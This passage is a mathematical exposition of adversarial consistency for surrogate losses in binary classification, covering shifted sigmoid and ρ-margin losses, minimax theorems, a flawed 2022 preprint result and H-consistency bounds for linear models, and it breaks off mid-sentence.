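The sigmoid loss shifted by τ = 1 is 1/(1 + e^(α−1)), with λ = 1/2. These are its values when the two labels are equally likely:

| Score α | Loss if the label is +1 | Loss if the label is −1 | Conditional risk |
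|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.998 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Raising the score from 0 to 3 lowers the loss on positive labels by 0.612 but raises it on negative labels by only 0.251. The risk is symmetric around zero, so minimizing it moves the score far from zero in either direction.

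Any shift τ > 0 makes the sigmoid calibrated, but very small and very large values both cause problems. With τ = 1, a function that changes sign in the ball has a surrogate excess of at least 0.231. With τ = 0.01, the guaranteed excess is only 0.0025, so a learner would have to get very close to the minimum before the loss ruled out sign changes. With τ = 5, the guaranteed excess rises to 0.493, but the slope of the loss at a score of 0 is only about 0.007, compared with 0.197 at τ = 1, so gradient descent would take much smaller steps there.

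The ρ-margin loss is also a shifted odd loss, with τ = ρ/2. Because it is flat for negative margins, it does not meet the strict-decrease assumption of Theorem 3.2, but the shorter argument covers it. Any positive shift also makes the ramp loss calibrated over all measurable functions. But for unit-norm linear models with ε = 0.1, adversarial training with a ramp shifted by 0.2 is not calibrated, because the models' scores are too small to reach the part of the loss where the risk falls. A measurable function can output a score of 1.2, which lowers the conditional risk at η = 1/2 from 0.6 to 0.5.

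In the published version, Meunier and colleagues suggest that such losses could reduce the gap that adversarial training leaves between a trained model and the optimum. They report no experiments, and they had proved only calibration for this class of losses.

### What the paper proves about consistency

Since calibration is necessary for consistency, no convex margin loss is consistent over all measurable functions, and neither is the unshifted sigmoid or ramp loss.

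The paper's positive result on consistency is that every margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, including the hinge and logistic losses, is adversarially consistent on distributions whose lowest adversarial risk is 0. The argument is simple when the loss φ is non-increasing and tends to 0. Some classifier is correct on the whole ball around almost every example, and giving its predictions very large scores brings the adversarial surrogate risk as close to 0 as desired. Every example on which the adversary succeeds has an adversarial surrogate loss of at least φ(0), so the adversarial risk of any f is at most its adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0).

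The Segments simulation showed that minimizing a surrogate risk over linear models may not minimize the adversarial risk, even when the lowest achievable adversarial risk is 0. On the same data, driving the adversarial hinge risk to its minimum over all measurable functions also drives the adversarial risk to 0.

For other distributions, Meunier and colleagues consider 0/1-like losses, their term for odd losses, shifted or not, that are scaled to tend to 1 for very negative margins and to 0 for very positive ones. They prove that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest adversarial risk if any two inputs have a midpoint, as in Euclidean space. To prove one inequality, they take a nearly optimal classifier and make its scores very large. For the other, they use a minimax theorem that Pydi and Jog proved in 2021. By this theorem, the adversary can choose an attack before the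 learner chooses a classifier without lowering the resulting risk.

For the ρ-margin loss, this equality implies consistency, although the paper does not draw that conclusion. The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is never negative and equals 1 whenever the adversary succeeds, so the adversarial risk of f is at most its surrogate risk. Since the two minimum risks are equal, the adversarial excess risk is also at most the surrogate excess risk.

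This argument does not work for the shifted sigmoid, whose value at 0 is less than 1. For all 0/1-like losses, Meunier and colleagues could show only the weaker result that if a sequence of functions minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk, its error under any fixed optimal attack approaches the lowest adversarial risk. An attack is optimal if it maximizes the lowest error that any classifier can achieve against it.

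This conclusion can hold trivially, as the example of the two noiseless points shows. An optimal attack with ε = 1 moves both points to 0.75. Under that attack every function has an error of 1/2, which is also the lowest adversarial risk, so the conclusion holds for any sequence of functions. This includes the earlier functions equal to 1/n below 0.75 and −1/n from 0.75 onward. Their adversarial risk stays at 1, although they also minimize the adversarial surrogate risk of the unshifted sigmoid loss in the limit.

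Shifting the loss rules out this sequence. With τ = 1, any function that misclassifies both points under attack has a surrogate risk of at least 0.731, while the minimum is 0.5. Meunier and colleagues identified the shift as what their proof lacked and left the question of consistency open. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) later proved that shifted odd losses are consistent in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

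### A counterexample with densities

In the counterexample in Meunier and colleagues' appendix, all the data sits at one input. Frank and Niles-Weed spread the data over a ball, which gives each class a density. In the version Frank uses, the inputs are uniform on the closed ball of radius ε around 0, and the two labels are equally likely everywhere. Let φ be convex and non-increasing, and let f_n be 1/n at 0 and −1/n elsewhere.

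Every input in the distribution is within ε of 0, the only point where f_n is positive, so the adversary can always reach that point. It can also always reach a point where f_n is negative. Thus m = −1/n and M = 1/n at every input, and the loss is φ(−1/n) for both labels. The adversarial surrogate risk is therefore φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) because φ is continuous.

No function has an adversarial surrogate risk below φ(0). An adversary never lowers a function's surrogate risk, and without an adversary the risk at each input is at least C*_φ(1/2), which equals φ(0) for a convex loss. The zero function attains this value. The sequence f_n therefore minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk.

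The adversarial risk of f_n is 1 for every n, since the adversary can make f_n misclassify every example. A constant classifier is wrong only on the examples with the other label, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. This is the minimum, because no classifier has a lower error even without an adversary.

The table compares the logistic loss with the sigmoid loss shifted by 1 on this sequence:

| n | Adversarial logistic risk (minimum 0.693) | Adversarial shifted sigmoid risk (minimum 0.500) | Adversarial risk (minimum 0.5) |
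|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.733 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.694 | 0.731 | 1 |

Continuous functions fail too, so the problem is not limited to functions that differ from a constant at a single point. Let x₁ be the first coordinate of x and take the linear functions x₁/n, with distance measured in the Euclidean norm. The adversary can only reach scores between −2ε/n and 2ε/n, so the surrogate risk again tends to φ(0). The lowest score in the ball around x is (x₁ − ε)/n, which is never positive, and the highest is (x₁ + ε)/n, which is positive at every input except one, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every n. The restriction to unit norm had excluded these functions.

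Comparing only exact minimizers would not reveal the failure. For the logistic loss, the minimizer is the zero function, which predicts the same label everywhere and is therefore adversarially optimal. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that in ordinary classification, a loss is consistent exactly when every minimizer of its risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimizes the error. The ball example shows that this test is not valid under attack, where one has to examine sequences of functions whose risk approaches the minimum.

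Frank describes the distribution as "fairly atypical", and later work links such failures to the adversarial Bayes classifier not being unique. The labels on the ball are pure noise, but consistency also fails for some distributions with noiseless labels. With ε = 1, one example has positive inputs uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] and negative inputs uniform on [1.4, 1.6], so each class has a density. Pairing each positive input x with the negative input x + 1.5 shows, as for the two points, that the lowest adversarial logistic risk is log 2 and the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2. The functions used for the two points again have adversarial logistic risk approaching log 2, while their adversarial risk stays at 1.

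### The June 2022 preprint

These examples contradict a preprint of 22 June 2022, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, in which Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) claimed that when the data have densities, a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when it is consistent in the ordinary sense. If this were true, adversarial training with the logistic or hinge loss would be consistent for practically any continuous data. The preprint also lists the sigmoid loss as adversarially consistent, but on the ball, the adversarial sigmoid risk of f_n tends to its minimum of 1/2 while the adversarial risk remains 1.

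One direction of the claim is correct. If a loss is inconsistent in ordinary classification, then for some label probability, a constant score with the wrong sign minimizes the surrogate risk. If every input has that label probability, the constant function with this score still minimizes the surrogate risk under attack, because the adversary cannot change its output, and it still makes the wrong prediction.

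The proof of the other direction considers the distribution of the data after an optimal attack. A sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk must approach the lowest conditional surrogate risk at almost every attacked input. If the loss is consistent in the ordinary sense, the sequence must also approach the lowest conditional error there. By Theorem 5 of the preprint, a sequence minimizes the adversarial risk if and only if it minimizes the conditional error at almost every attacked input, which completes the proof.

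The "only if" half of Theorem 5 holds, but the "if" half is false. The appendix proof of the "if" half equates the adversarial risk of each function g_n in the sequence with its error under the fixed optimal attack. An adversary who knows g_n can choose a different attack, so the adversarial risk is at least as large as that error and can be larger. The proof treats optimality at each attacked input as sufficient when it is only necessary.

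The ball example shows the mistake. Leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, because the labels are already as uninformative as possible. Both predictions then have a conditional error of 1/2 at every input, so every function satisfies the condition in Theorem 5. According to the theorem, every classifier, including f_n, would then minimize the adversarial risk. Meunier and colleagues had reached the same intermediate step with their result on fixed optimal attacks and described it as much weaker than consistency.

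Other parts of the preprint do not depend on this step. Its bound for the ρ-margin loss, that the adversarial excess risk is at most the surrogate excess risk, follows from the argument given above. The preprint states the same bound for the ramp loss, but the ball is a counterexample. Frank and Niles-Weed also derive a version for a restricted class H. If the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk in H is within δ of the lowest over all measurable functions, then the adversarial excess risk within H is at most the surrogate excess risk within H plus δ. This is compatible with the negative theorem for linear models because δ can be large for them. In the example of two inputs 100° apart, with ρ = 0.6, δ is 0.333, and the linear model with the lowest surrogate risk has an adversarial excess risk of 0.2.

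Another theorem in the preprint accounts for the adversary's response and applies to any function f that attains its minimum and maximum on every ball. If the adversary uses the worst attack for f, and B is the lowest ordinary surrogate risk any function can have on the attacked data, then ψ of the adversarial excess risk is at most the adversarial surrogate risk of f minus B. For x₁/n on the ball, the worst attack moves positive examples by ε in one direction and negative examples by ε in the other. The attacked classes no longer overlap, so B is 0 for the logistic loss, and the right-hand side stays near 0.693 instead of tending to 0. The left-hand side is ψ(1/2), about 0.131. The inequality holds, but it does not give consistency, because B can be well below the lowest adversarial surrogate risk.

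In May 2023 Frank and Niles-Weed reversed their conclusion about convex losses. They present the ball example as proof that every loss with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0) is inconsistent, and write that, to their knowledge, no adversarially consistent risk had been known before. Their review of earlier work does not mention their preprint. They prove that a loss is consistent exactly when C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), the same condition that Meunier and colleagues had found for calibration.

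## 2021 to 2023: The minimax theorem and the exact condition for consistency

The 2023 consistency proof uses two facts about the adversarial risk. Some classifier attains its minimum, and this minimum stays the same if the adversary has to choose an attack before seeing the classifier. Both facts need proof, whereas without an adversary the first is immediate and the second does not apply.

### Why an optimal robust classifier exists

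Under attack, the prediction at one point affects the loss at every input within ε of it, so one cannot build an optimal classifier point by point. A sequence of classifiers might approach the infimum of the adversarial risk without any classifier attaining it.

Let A be the set of points where a classifier predicts +1, and let the expansion of a set be all points within ε of it. A negative example incurs an adversarial loss when it lies in the expansion of A, and a positive example does when it lies in the expansion of A's complement. The adversarial risk is the total probability of these two events, so it is defined only if both expansions are measurable. Pydi and Jog (2022) showed in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that measurability can fail, because for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set (one built from open sets by countable operations) whose expansion is not Borel.

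Another difficulty is that the limit of a sequence of expanded sets can differ from the expansion of the limit. On the real line, for example, the intervals (0, 1/n) shrink to the empty set as n grows, and the expansion of the empty set is empty, but the expansions of these intervals shrink to the interval from −ε to ε.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri dealt with both problems in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2021). They worked with universally measurable sets, a larger family than the Borel sets, and proved that expanding a set in this family gives another set in the family. Their main theorem states that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists for every distribution on Euclidean space if the unit ball of the norm is strictly convex or a polytope. This covers the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the sum of absolute values. They write that the result holds for all norms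 but leave that proof to an extended version.

The minimizer in their theorem also has what they call pseudo-certifiable robustness, meaning that every point lies in some ball of radius ε on which the prediction is constant. The ball need not be centred at the point, so this is weaker than robustness at every point, which only a constant classifier can have. A classifier that predicts +1 at a single isolated point lacks the property, and Awasthi and colleagues show that removing such points never increases the adversarial risk. In the uniform-ball example, removing the one positive point lowers the risk from 1 to 1/2.

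For existence alone, a short argument works with any norm. Take two classifiers that predict +1 on A and on B. The ball around a negative example meets A ∪ B only if it meets A or B, and it meets A ∩ B only if it meets both. The same holds for positive examples and the complements of the sets. Counting the adversary's successes gives

R_adv(A ∪ B) + R_adv(A ∩ B) ≤ R_adv(A) + R_adv(B).

Pydi and Jog use the theory of capacities to prove an inequality of this form for expanded sets. Because R_adv(A ∩ B) is at least R*_adv, the excess risk of A ∪ B is at most the sum of the excess risks of A and B.

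Let A₁, A₂, … be sets such that A_n has an excess risk of at most 2^(−n). The union of A_m and all later sets has an excess risk of at most 2^(−m) + 2^(−m−1) + …, which is 2^(1−m). These unions shrink as m grows, and their intersection has an excess risk of 0, so it is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The risk bounds carry over to limits of nested sets because an adversary who succeeds on an example against the limiting set also succeeds against all sufficiently late sets in the sequence.

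### The infinity-Wasserstein ball

The adversary can move first only if an attack is described without reference to a classifier. Let P₊ and P₋ denote the parts of the data distribution with labels +1 and −1, whose total masses add up to 1. An attack replaces them with two new distributions, P′₊ and P′₋. The adversary knows the labels, so it can move the two parts separately.

The infinity-Wasserstein distance W∞ measures how far an attack moves the data. A coupling of P and P′ is a joint distribution of starting and end points that describes one way to rearrange P into P′. W∞(P, P′) is the smallest achievable maximum distance between starting and end points over all couplings, where the maximum ignores sets of probability zero. The infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains all P′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ ε, which are the distributions that an adversary can produce by moving each point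 at most ε.

W∞ differs from the transport distance in the 2018 result on proper losses, which was an average. If all the data are at 0 and 1% of them move to 10, the average distance is 0.1 but W∞ is 10.

For a fixed classifier, the adversarial risk is the same whether the adversary perturbs the data distribution or moves each point to the worst point in its ball. Pydi and Jog proved this for the 0-1 loss and, under mild measurability conditions, for general losses. They also compared earlier definitions of adversarial risk in which the adversary applies a fixed or randomized map. For the 0-1 loss and Borel sets, all of these definitions agree.

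Deterministic maps and the infinity-Wasserstein ball no longer give the same value when the adversary moves first. Let ε = 1, and suppose the data have positive examples at 0 and 3, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and negative examples at 1.5, with probability 0.5. A classifier cannot be robust at 1.5 and also at 0 or 3, because the balls overlap. Under attack it must misclassify either the negative examples or both groups of positive ones, so the lowest adversarial risk is 0.5. A deterministic map sends all the negative examples to one point, where they can meet only one of the positive groups, so the best classifier for the attacked data has an error of at most 0.3. The infinity-Wasserstein ball lets the adversary split the negative examples, sending 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 2.25. Moving the positive examples at 0 and 3 to the same two points then forces an error of 0.5.

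### The minimax theorem

On attacked data, let η′ be the probability of the label +1 at each point. The ordinary Bayes risk of these data is the average of min{η′, 1 − η′}. Every attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, because for any f

R_adv(f) ≥ error of f on the attacked data ≥ Bayes risk of the attacked data.

The left inequality holds because an adversary who knows f can still choose this attack. The minimax theorem states that the best of these lower bounds is exact:

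lowest adversarial risk = largest Bayes risk that an attack can create.

Pydi and Jog proved the minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss, in Euclidean space and in more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint. In the Euclidean case they assumed that both classes have densities, a restriction that Frank and Niles-Weed later removed.

Pydi and Jog describe the result as a zero-sum game between a learner who chooses the classifier and an adversary who chooses the attack. The game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In another two-point example with ε = 1, positive examples are at 0 with probability 0.6 and negative examples are at 1.5 with probability 0.4. In one equilibrium, the learner predicts +1 everywhere and the adversary moves all the data to 0.75. The learner's error is 0.4. No other classifier has a lower error on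 the attacked data, and no other attack can raise the error of the constant prediction.

The equilibrium also agrees with the earlier pairing argument for lower bounds on robustness, since the adversary can move both examples of a pair to their midpoint. The earlier theorem on optimal transport assumed that the classes were equally frequent. Pydi and Jog extended it to unequal class frequencies by using a version of transport that leaves some mass unpaired. In the example, all 0.4 of the negative mass is paired with positive mass, and 0.2 of the positive mass is left unpaired.

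### The same theorem for surrogate losses

In Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, the corresponding theorem covers every margin loss that is non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous and tends to 0 for large margins. (Lower semicontinuous means that the loss never jumps up in a limit, so every continuous loss qualifies.) Write R_adv,φ(f) for the adversarial surrogate risk and R*_adv,φ for its lowest value. Then

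R*_adv,φ = largest average of C*_φ(η′) that an attack can create.

The right-hand side is the largest value the adversary can give to the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. The theorem does not require densities, and at ε = 0 it reduces to the formula for R*_φ in ordinary classification.

In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, moving all the data to 0.75 gives η′ = 0.6 there. For the logistic loss, C*_φ(0.6) is 0.6730, as in the first worked example of a conditional risk. The constant function log 1.5, about 0.405, has the same adversarial surrogate risk because an adversary cannot change its output. Both sides of the equation are therefore 0.6730.

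The proof of the theorem starts from Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, a classical result that equates the minimum of a convex problem with the maximum of a concave one. For a non-convex φ, the adversarial surrogate risk is not convex in f. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace φ(f) and φ(−f) by two separate non-negative functions h₁ and h₀, and require only that

ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C*_φ(η) for every x and every η between 0 and 1.

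This larger problem is convex, and duality gives the adversary's side of the equation. The rest of the proof shows that the extra freedom does not lower the minimum. It uses the solution to the adversary's problem for the exponential loss to construct a function η̂, which is defined at every point the adversary can reach and serves as a label probability under attack. For any φ, giving each point x the smallest score that is optimal for the label probability η̂(x) minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk, if infinite scores are allowed.

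The same η̂ works for every loss. In the example, η̂ can be 0.6 everywhere, so constant functions are optimal, with values log 1.5 for the logistic loss, 1 for the hinge loss and ρ for the ρ-margin loss. A single attack is also optimal for all these losses.

A function f and an attack are both optimal exactly when they satisfy two conditions, known as complementary slackness:

- the attack raises the surrogate risk of f as much as any attack can
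- f has the lowest possible conditional surrogate risk at almost every attacked point.

Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which perturbations designed for one network also fool another. An optimal attack depends only on the data distribution and is the strongest attack against every minimizer. They say that computing such attacks is an open problem, and they recommend designing algorithms that update the model and the attack together. Adversarial training instead searches for new perturbations against each successive model.

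The explanation of transfer attacks should be applied with care to trained networks, which are at best near-minimizers. In the uniform-ball example, leaving the data in place is an optimal attack. Against the functions f_n, this attack comes close to the largest possible logistic loss but causes errors on only half the data, while an attack tailored to f_n causes errors on all of it. For a convex loss, a fixed attack can therefore be nearly optimal in surrogate loss but far from optimal in the number of errors.

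### The exact condition

Frank and Niles-Weed used these theorems in 2023 to determine which losses are adversarially consistent. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to 0 for large margins. The last assumption costs little, since subtracting a constant from a loss changes no excess risk. Under these assumptions, φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

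C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

When both labels are equally likely, some score must have a lower conditional surrogate risk than a score of 0.

The uniform-ball example shows that the condition is necessary. Its argument uses convexity only to conclude that C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), so it works for any loss with this equality. Every convex loss has it because Jensen's inequality gives ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0), as in the proofs about calibration, so no convex loss is adversarially consistent. The unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses are also inconsistent, because their symmetry gives the same equality.

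| Loss | φ(0) | C*_φ(1/2) | Smallest size of an optimal score at η = 1/2 | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Ramp shifted by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | infinite | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | ρ | yes |

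As the fourth column shows, for each consistent loss the optimal scores stay at least some fixed distance from 0, whatever the label probability. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the condition holds exactly when this is true. For the ρ-margin loss this distance is ρ. The shifted sigmoid loss has its optimum only at infinite scores.

### Why the condition is sufficient

Suppose φ satisfies the condition, and let f₁, f₂, … be functions whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to R*_adv,φ. Fix an attack that is optimal for φ. For every n,

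R_adv,φ(f_n) ≥ surrogate risk of f_n on the attacked data ≥ R*_adv,φ.

The right inequality holds because, by the minimax theorem, the lowest surrogate risk on these attacked data is exactly R*_adv,φ. Since the left side tends to R*_adv,φ, both inequalities become equalities in the limit. The surrogate excess risk of f_n on the attacked data therefore tends to 0, and so does the response gap, which is the additional surrogate loss the adversary could cause by choosing the worst point in each ball for f_n instead of keeping to the fixed attack.

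The next step shows that f_n has few scores near 0 on the attacked data. Choose c > 0 so that φ(c) is strictly between C*_φ(1/2) and φ(0). If a score α lies between −c and c, both φ(α) and φ(−α) are at least φ(c), so the conditional risk is at least φ(c) for any η. The minimum C*_φ(η) never exceeds C*_φ(1/2). Each such score therefore has a surrogate excess of at least

δ = φ(c) − C*_φ(1/2) > 0.

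The share of attacked points with scores between −c and c is at most the average excess divided by δ. The average excess tends to 0, so this share does too. Frank and Niles-Weed obtain c and δ by a compactness argument, which is less direct than the calculation here. For the sigmoid loss shifted by 1, one can take c = 0.5, which gives φ(c) = 0.622 and δ = 0.122.

Suppose the fixed attack moves a positive example from x to x*, and the adversary can make f_n misclassify the example somewhere in the ball around x. The worst surrogate loss in the ball is then at least φ(0). If f_n(x*) is also greater than c, the loss at x* is at most φ(c), so the example contributes at least φ(0) − φ(c) to the response gap. This difference is 0.109 for the shifted sigmoid loss. Because the gap tends to 0, examples that meet both conditions become rare.

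On almost all positive examples where the adversary can succeed, f_n(x*) is therefore at most c. Scores between −c and c are also rare, so f_n(x*) is usually below −c and the fixed attack already causes an error. The same argument applies to negative examples. In the limit, an adversary who knows f_n causes no more errors than the fixed attack.

The remaining problem is ordinary classification on the attacked data. The condition implies C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η, so φ satisfies the criterion for ordinary consistency. The error of f_n on the attacked data therefore tends to the Bayes risk of those data, which is at most R*_adv because the Bayes risk under any attack is a lower bound on R*_adv. This proves that R_adv(f_n) tends to R*_adv.

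For a convex loss, the argument fails at the step about scores near 0. At η = 1/2 the excess of such scores has no positive lower bound, and a function can take tiny values of both signs within each ball while its response gap vanishes. The June 2022 preprint did not account for this failure because it used the excess on the attacked data but not the response gap.

Calibration alone could not have given this proof, although the conditions for calibration and consistency are the same. The usual step from calibration to consistency needs minimizability, which fails whenever the adversary raises the minimum surrogate risk. The minimax theorem provides a substitute because, on the data after an optimal attack, the minimum adversarial surrogate risk is an average of minima at single points, as it is without an adversary. Arguments about single points therefore apply to the attacked data. Frank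 and Niles-Weed note that their technique extends to other sets of perturbations for which similar existence and minimax theorems hold.

### A linear bound for the ρ-margin loss

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed derive a linear bound that shows how small the adversarial surrogate risk must be for the adversarial risk to be acceptable, which consistency alone does not establish. The adversarial risk never exceeds the adversarial ρ-margin risk, so the bound follows, as before, once the two minimum risks are known to be equal.

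The minimax theorems give this equality because the ρ-margin loss has the same lowest conditional risk as the 0-1 loss. For a score α between 0 and ρ, the conditional risk is

η(1 − α/ρ) + (1 − η) = 1 − ηα/ρ,

which falls to 1 − η at α = ρ and stays there. Negative scores can reach η in the same way. Hence C*_φ(η) = min{η, 1 − η}.

The two minimum risks are therefore maxima of the same quantity over the same attacks. It follows that

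R_adv(f) − R*_adv ≤ R_adv,φ(f) − R*_adv,φ.

This holds for every distribution, every measurable f and every ρ > 0. If the excess ρ-margin risk is 0.02, the excess adversarial risk is at most 0.02. The hinge loss achieves the same rate in ordinary classification. The consistency of the ρ-margin loss follows without the longer proof.

The example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 shows when the bound is tight. Let ρ = 1, so that both minimum risks are 0.4:

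| Function | Excess adversarial risk | Excess adversarial ρ-margin risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0.3 |
| −1 everywhere | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 below 0.75, −1 from there on | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If all scores are at least ρ in absolute value, the ρ-margin loss equals the 0-1 loss and the bound is an equality, so the constant on the right-hand side cannot be smaller. With smaller scores, the surrogate excess can be large even when the predictions are optimal.

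The same comparison gives another proof of the minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss. Let f* minimize the adversarial ρ-margin risk, and take an attack that is optimal for this loss. Then

Bayes risk of the attacked data ≤ R_adv(f*) ≤ R_adv,φ(f*) = Bayes risk of the attacked data.

All the terms must be equal. No classifier has an adversarial risk below the Bayes risk on the left, so f* is an adversarial Bayes classifier, and the attack creates the largest possible Bayes risk. Frank and Niles-Weed use this argument to prove Pydi and Jog's theorem without assuming densities. The argument also gives another proof that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists for any norm.

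Even with this bound, the ρ-margin loss is not easy to minimize, because its slope is 0 at every negative margin. An example whose worst margin is negative therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. The shifted sigmoid loss still slopes downward at negative margins, but the proof of the bound does not cover it because its value at a margin of 0 is less than 1. Frank and Niles-Weed left bounds for other losses as an open problem, which Frank took up in 2025.

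### Why linear models are different

No continuous margin loss, including the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, is consistent for unit-norm linear models. This doesn't contradict the bound, because excess risk is relative to a different minimum in each result. The bound requires the lowest adversarial risk to equal the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk, and the minimax theorems prove this only when the learner can use every measurable function.

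In the example of two inputs 100° apart, the linear model with the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk has zero excess surrogate risk within its class, but its excess adversarial risk is 0.2. Relative to all measurable functions, its excess surrogate risk is 0.333, and the bound holds.

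## 2022 onward: H-consistency bounds for linear models and shallow networks

The linear bound for the ρ-margin loss holds when the learner can use every measurable function, but it fails for linear models in the example of two inputs 100° apart. In *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) derived inequalities that apply within a given hypothesis class H, with correction terms for how far the functions in H fall short of the best possible answer at each input. Zhong, a co-author, sets out the current theory.

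### Why a limit is not enough

Consistency over all measurable functions means that if the surrogate risk tends to R*_φ, the error tends to R*. If the best linear model has a logistic risk 0.02 above R*_φ, no sequence of linear models meets this condition. Consistency then guarantees nothing for a learner that uses linear models, however much data it has. Even when a sequence meets the condition, the limit gives no information about the error after training on a given number of examples.

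The excess-risk bounds of the 2006 theory apply to any function, including those in H, but they measure surrogate risk relative to R*_φ, the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function. They therefore include the approximation error, which is the gap between R*_φ and the lowest surrogate risk in H. Suppose this gap is 0.02 for the logistic loss and linear models, and training brings the logistic risk to within 0.0002 of the best linear model's. The excess over R*_φ is then 0.0202, and the square-root bound limits the excess error only to about 0.2. Without the approximation error, the limit would be 0.02.

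An H-consistency bound measures both risks from the best that H can achieve. In its basic form it is an inequality

R_target(f) − R*_target(H) ≤ Γ(R_sur(f) − R*_sur(H))

for every f in H and every distribution in some specified set. Here R*(H) is the lowest risk in H, and Γ is a non-decreasing function. If Γ is continuous at 0 and Γ(0) = 0, the inequality implies consistency within H. It also applies to finite samples, because standard learning theory limits the surrogate excess risk within H in terms of the sample size and the complexity of H, and Γ converts that limit into one on the target error.

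### The minimizability gap

Inequalities of this basic form often fail for the same reason that calibration does not imply consistency: Steinwart's minimizability condition may not hold. The minimizability gap measures by how much it fails:

M(H) = R*(H) − E[C*_H(X)],

where C*_H(x) is again the lowest conditional risk in H at x. Equivalently, the gap is the smallest average of C(f, X) − C*_H(X) over the functions f in H. It is zero exactly when the condition holds.

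Zhong shows that a zero gap is a demanding condition for losses that depend only on the score at x. Suppose the labels are noiseless, the loss is strictly decreasing, the scores available at every input form the same bounded interval, and some function in H attains the lowest risk. Then the gap is zero only if that function gives the highest available score to almost every positive input and the lowest to almost every negative one. Linear functions passed through a steep sigmoid can come close to this when a hyperplane separates the classes.

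In ordinary classification, the gap is at most the approximation error, as *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes, and it vanishes when H contains every measurable function. Neither statement holds with an adversary. For the noiseless points at 0 and 1.5 with ε = 1, the class of all measurable functions has no approximation error, but its gap for the adversarial 0-1 loss is 1/2. For that class, the gap is always R*_adv − R*, the amount by which the adversary raises the lowest possible error.

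A restricted class can have a gap even when the adversary causes no such increase. Suppose there are two equally likely examples, x = −0.5 with label −1 and x = 0.5 with label +1, and ε = 0.1. The class consists of the functions f(x) = wx + b with |w| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 0.5, and the surrogate is the supremum-based ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1.

For the positive input alone, the best choice is w = 1 and b = 0.5. The lowest score in the ball is then 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.1. For the negative input alone, b = −0.5 gives the same loss. The average of the best conditional risks is therefore 0.1.

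A single model cannot have both intercepts. With w = 1 and b = 0, the worst margin is 0.4 at each input, so the surrogate risk is 0.6. With b = 0.5, the worst margins are 0.9 and −0.1, the losses are 0.1 and 1, and the risk is 0.55. This is the lowest surrogate risk in the class, so the gap is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. The adversarial 0-1 loss has no gap because the model with b = 0 is robust at both inputs, but minimizing the surrogate risk selects a model that is robust at only one.

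### From one input to the whole distribution

The general theorem starts from a comparison at single inputs. Write ΔC(f, x) for the amount by which the conditional risk of f at x exceeds C*_H(x). Suppose there is a convex function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 such that, for every f in H and every x,

Ψ(ΔC_target(f, x)) ≤ ΔC_sur(f, x).

Then for every f in H,

Ψ(R_target(f) − R*_target(H) + M_target(H)) ≤ R_sur(f) − R*_sur(H) + M_sur(H).

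The proof extends the 2006 argument for the ψ-transform. By the definition of the gap, R(f) − R*(H) + M(H) equals R(f) − E[C*_H(X)], which is the average of ΔC(f, X). Jensen's inequality and the comparison at each input then give the bound.

A second version uses a concave function Γ with ΔC_target ≤ Γ(ΔC_sur) at every input, and gives

R_target(f) − R*_target(H) ≤ Γ(R_sur(f) − R*_sur(H) + M_sur(H)) − M_target(H).

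Both versions also allow the comparison to fail where the target excess is below a chosen tolerance, at the cost of an extra term.

When both gaps are zero, this is a basic H-consistency bound. Otherwise, as the surrogate excess risk within H goes to zero, the upper bound on the target excess risk approaches Γ(M_sur(H)) − M_target(H). Awasthi and colleagues call their guarantees significantly stronger than H-consistency, which is accurate when this difference is zero. When it is positive, the bound doesn't imply consistency.

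For ordinary classification, the theorem recovers the ψ-transform bound when H contains every measurable function. For smaller classes, the limits on the scores enter the result. Take the linear models

f(x) = w · x + b, with ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B,

on inputs in the unit ball. (If ‖·‖ on the inputs is not the Euclidean norm, the norm of w is its dual.) The largest valid Ψ is:

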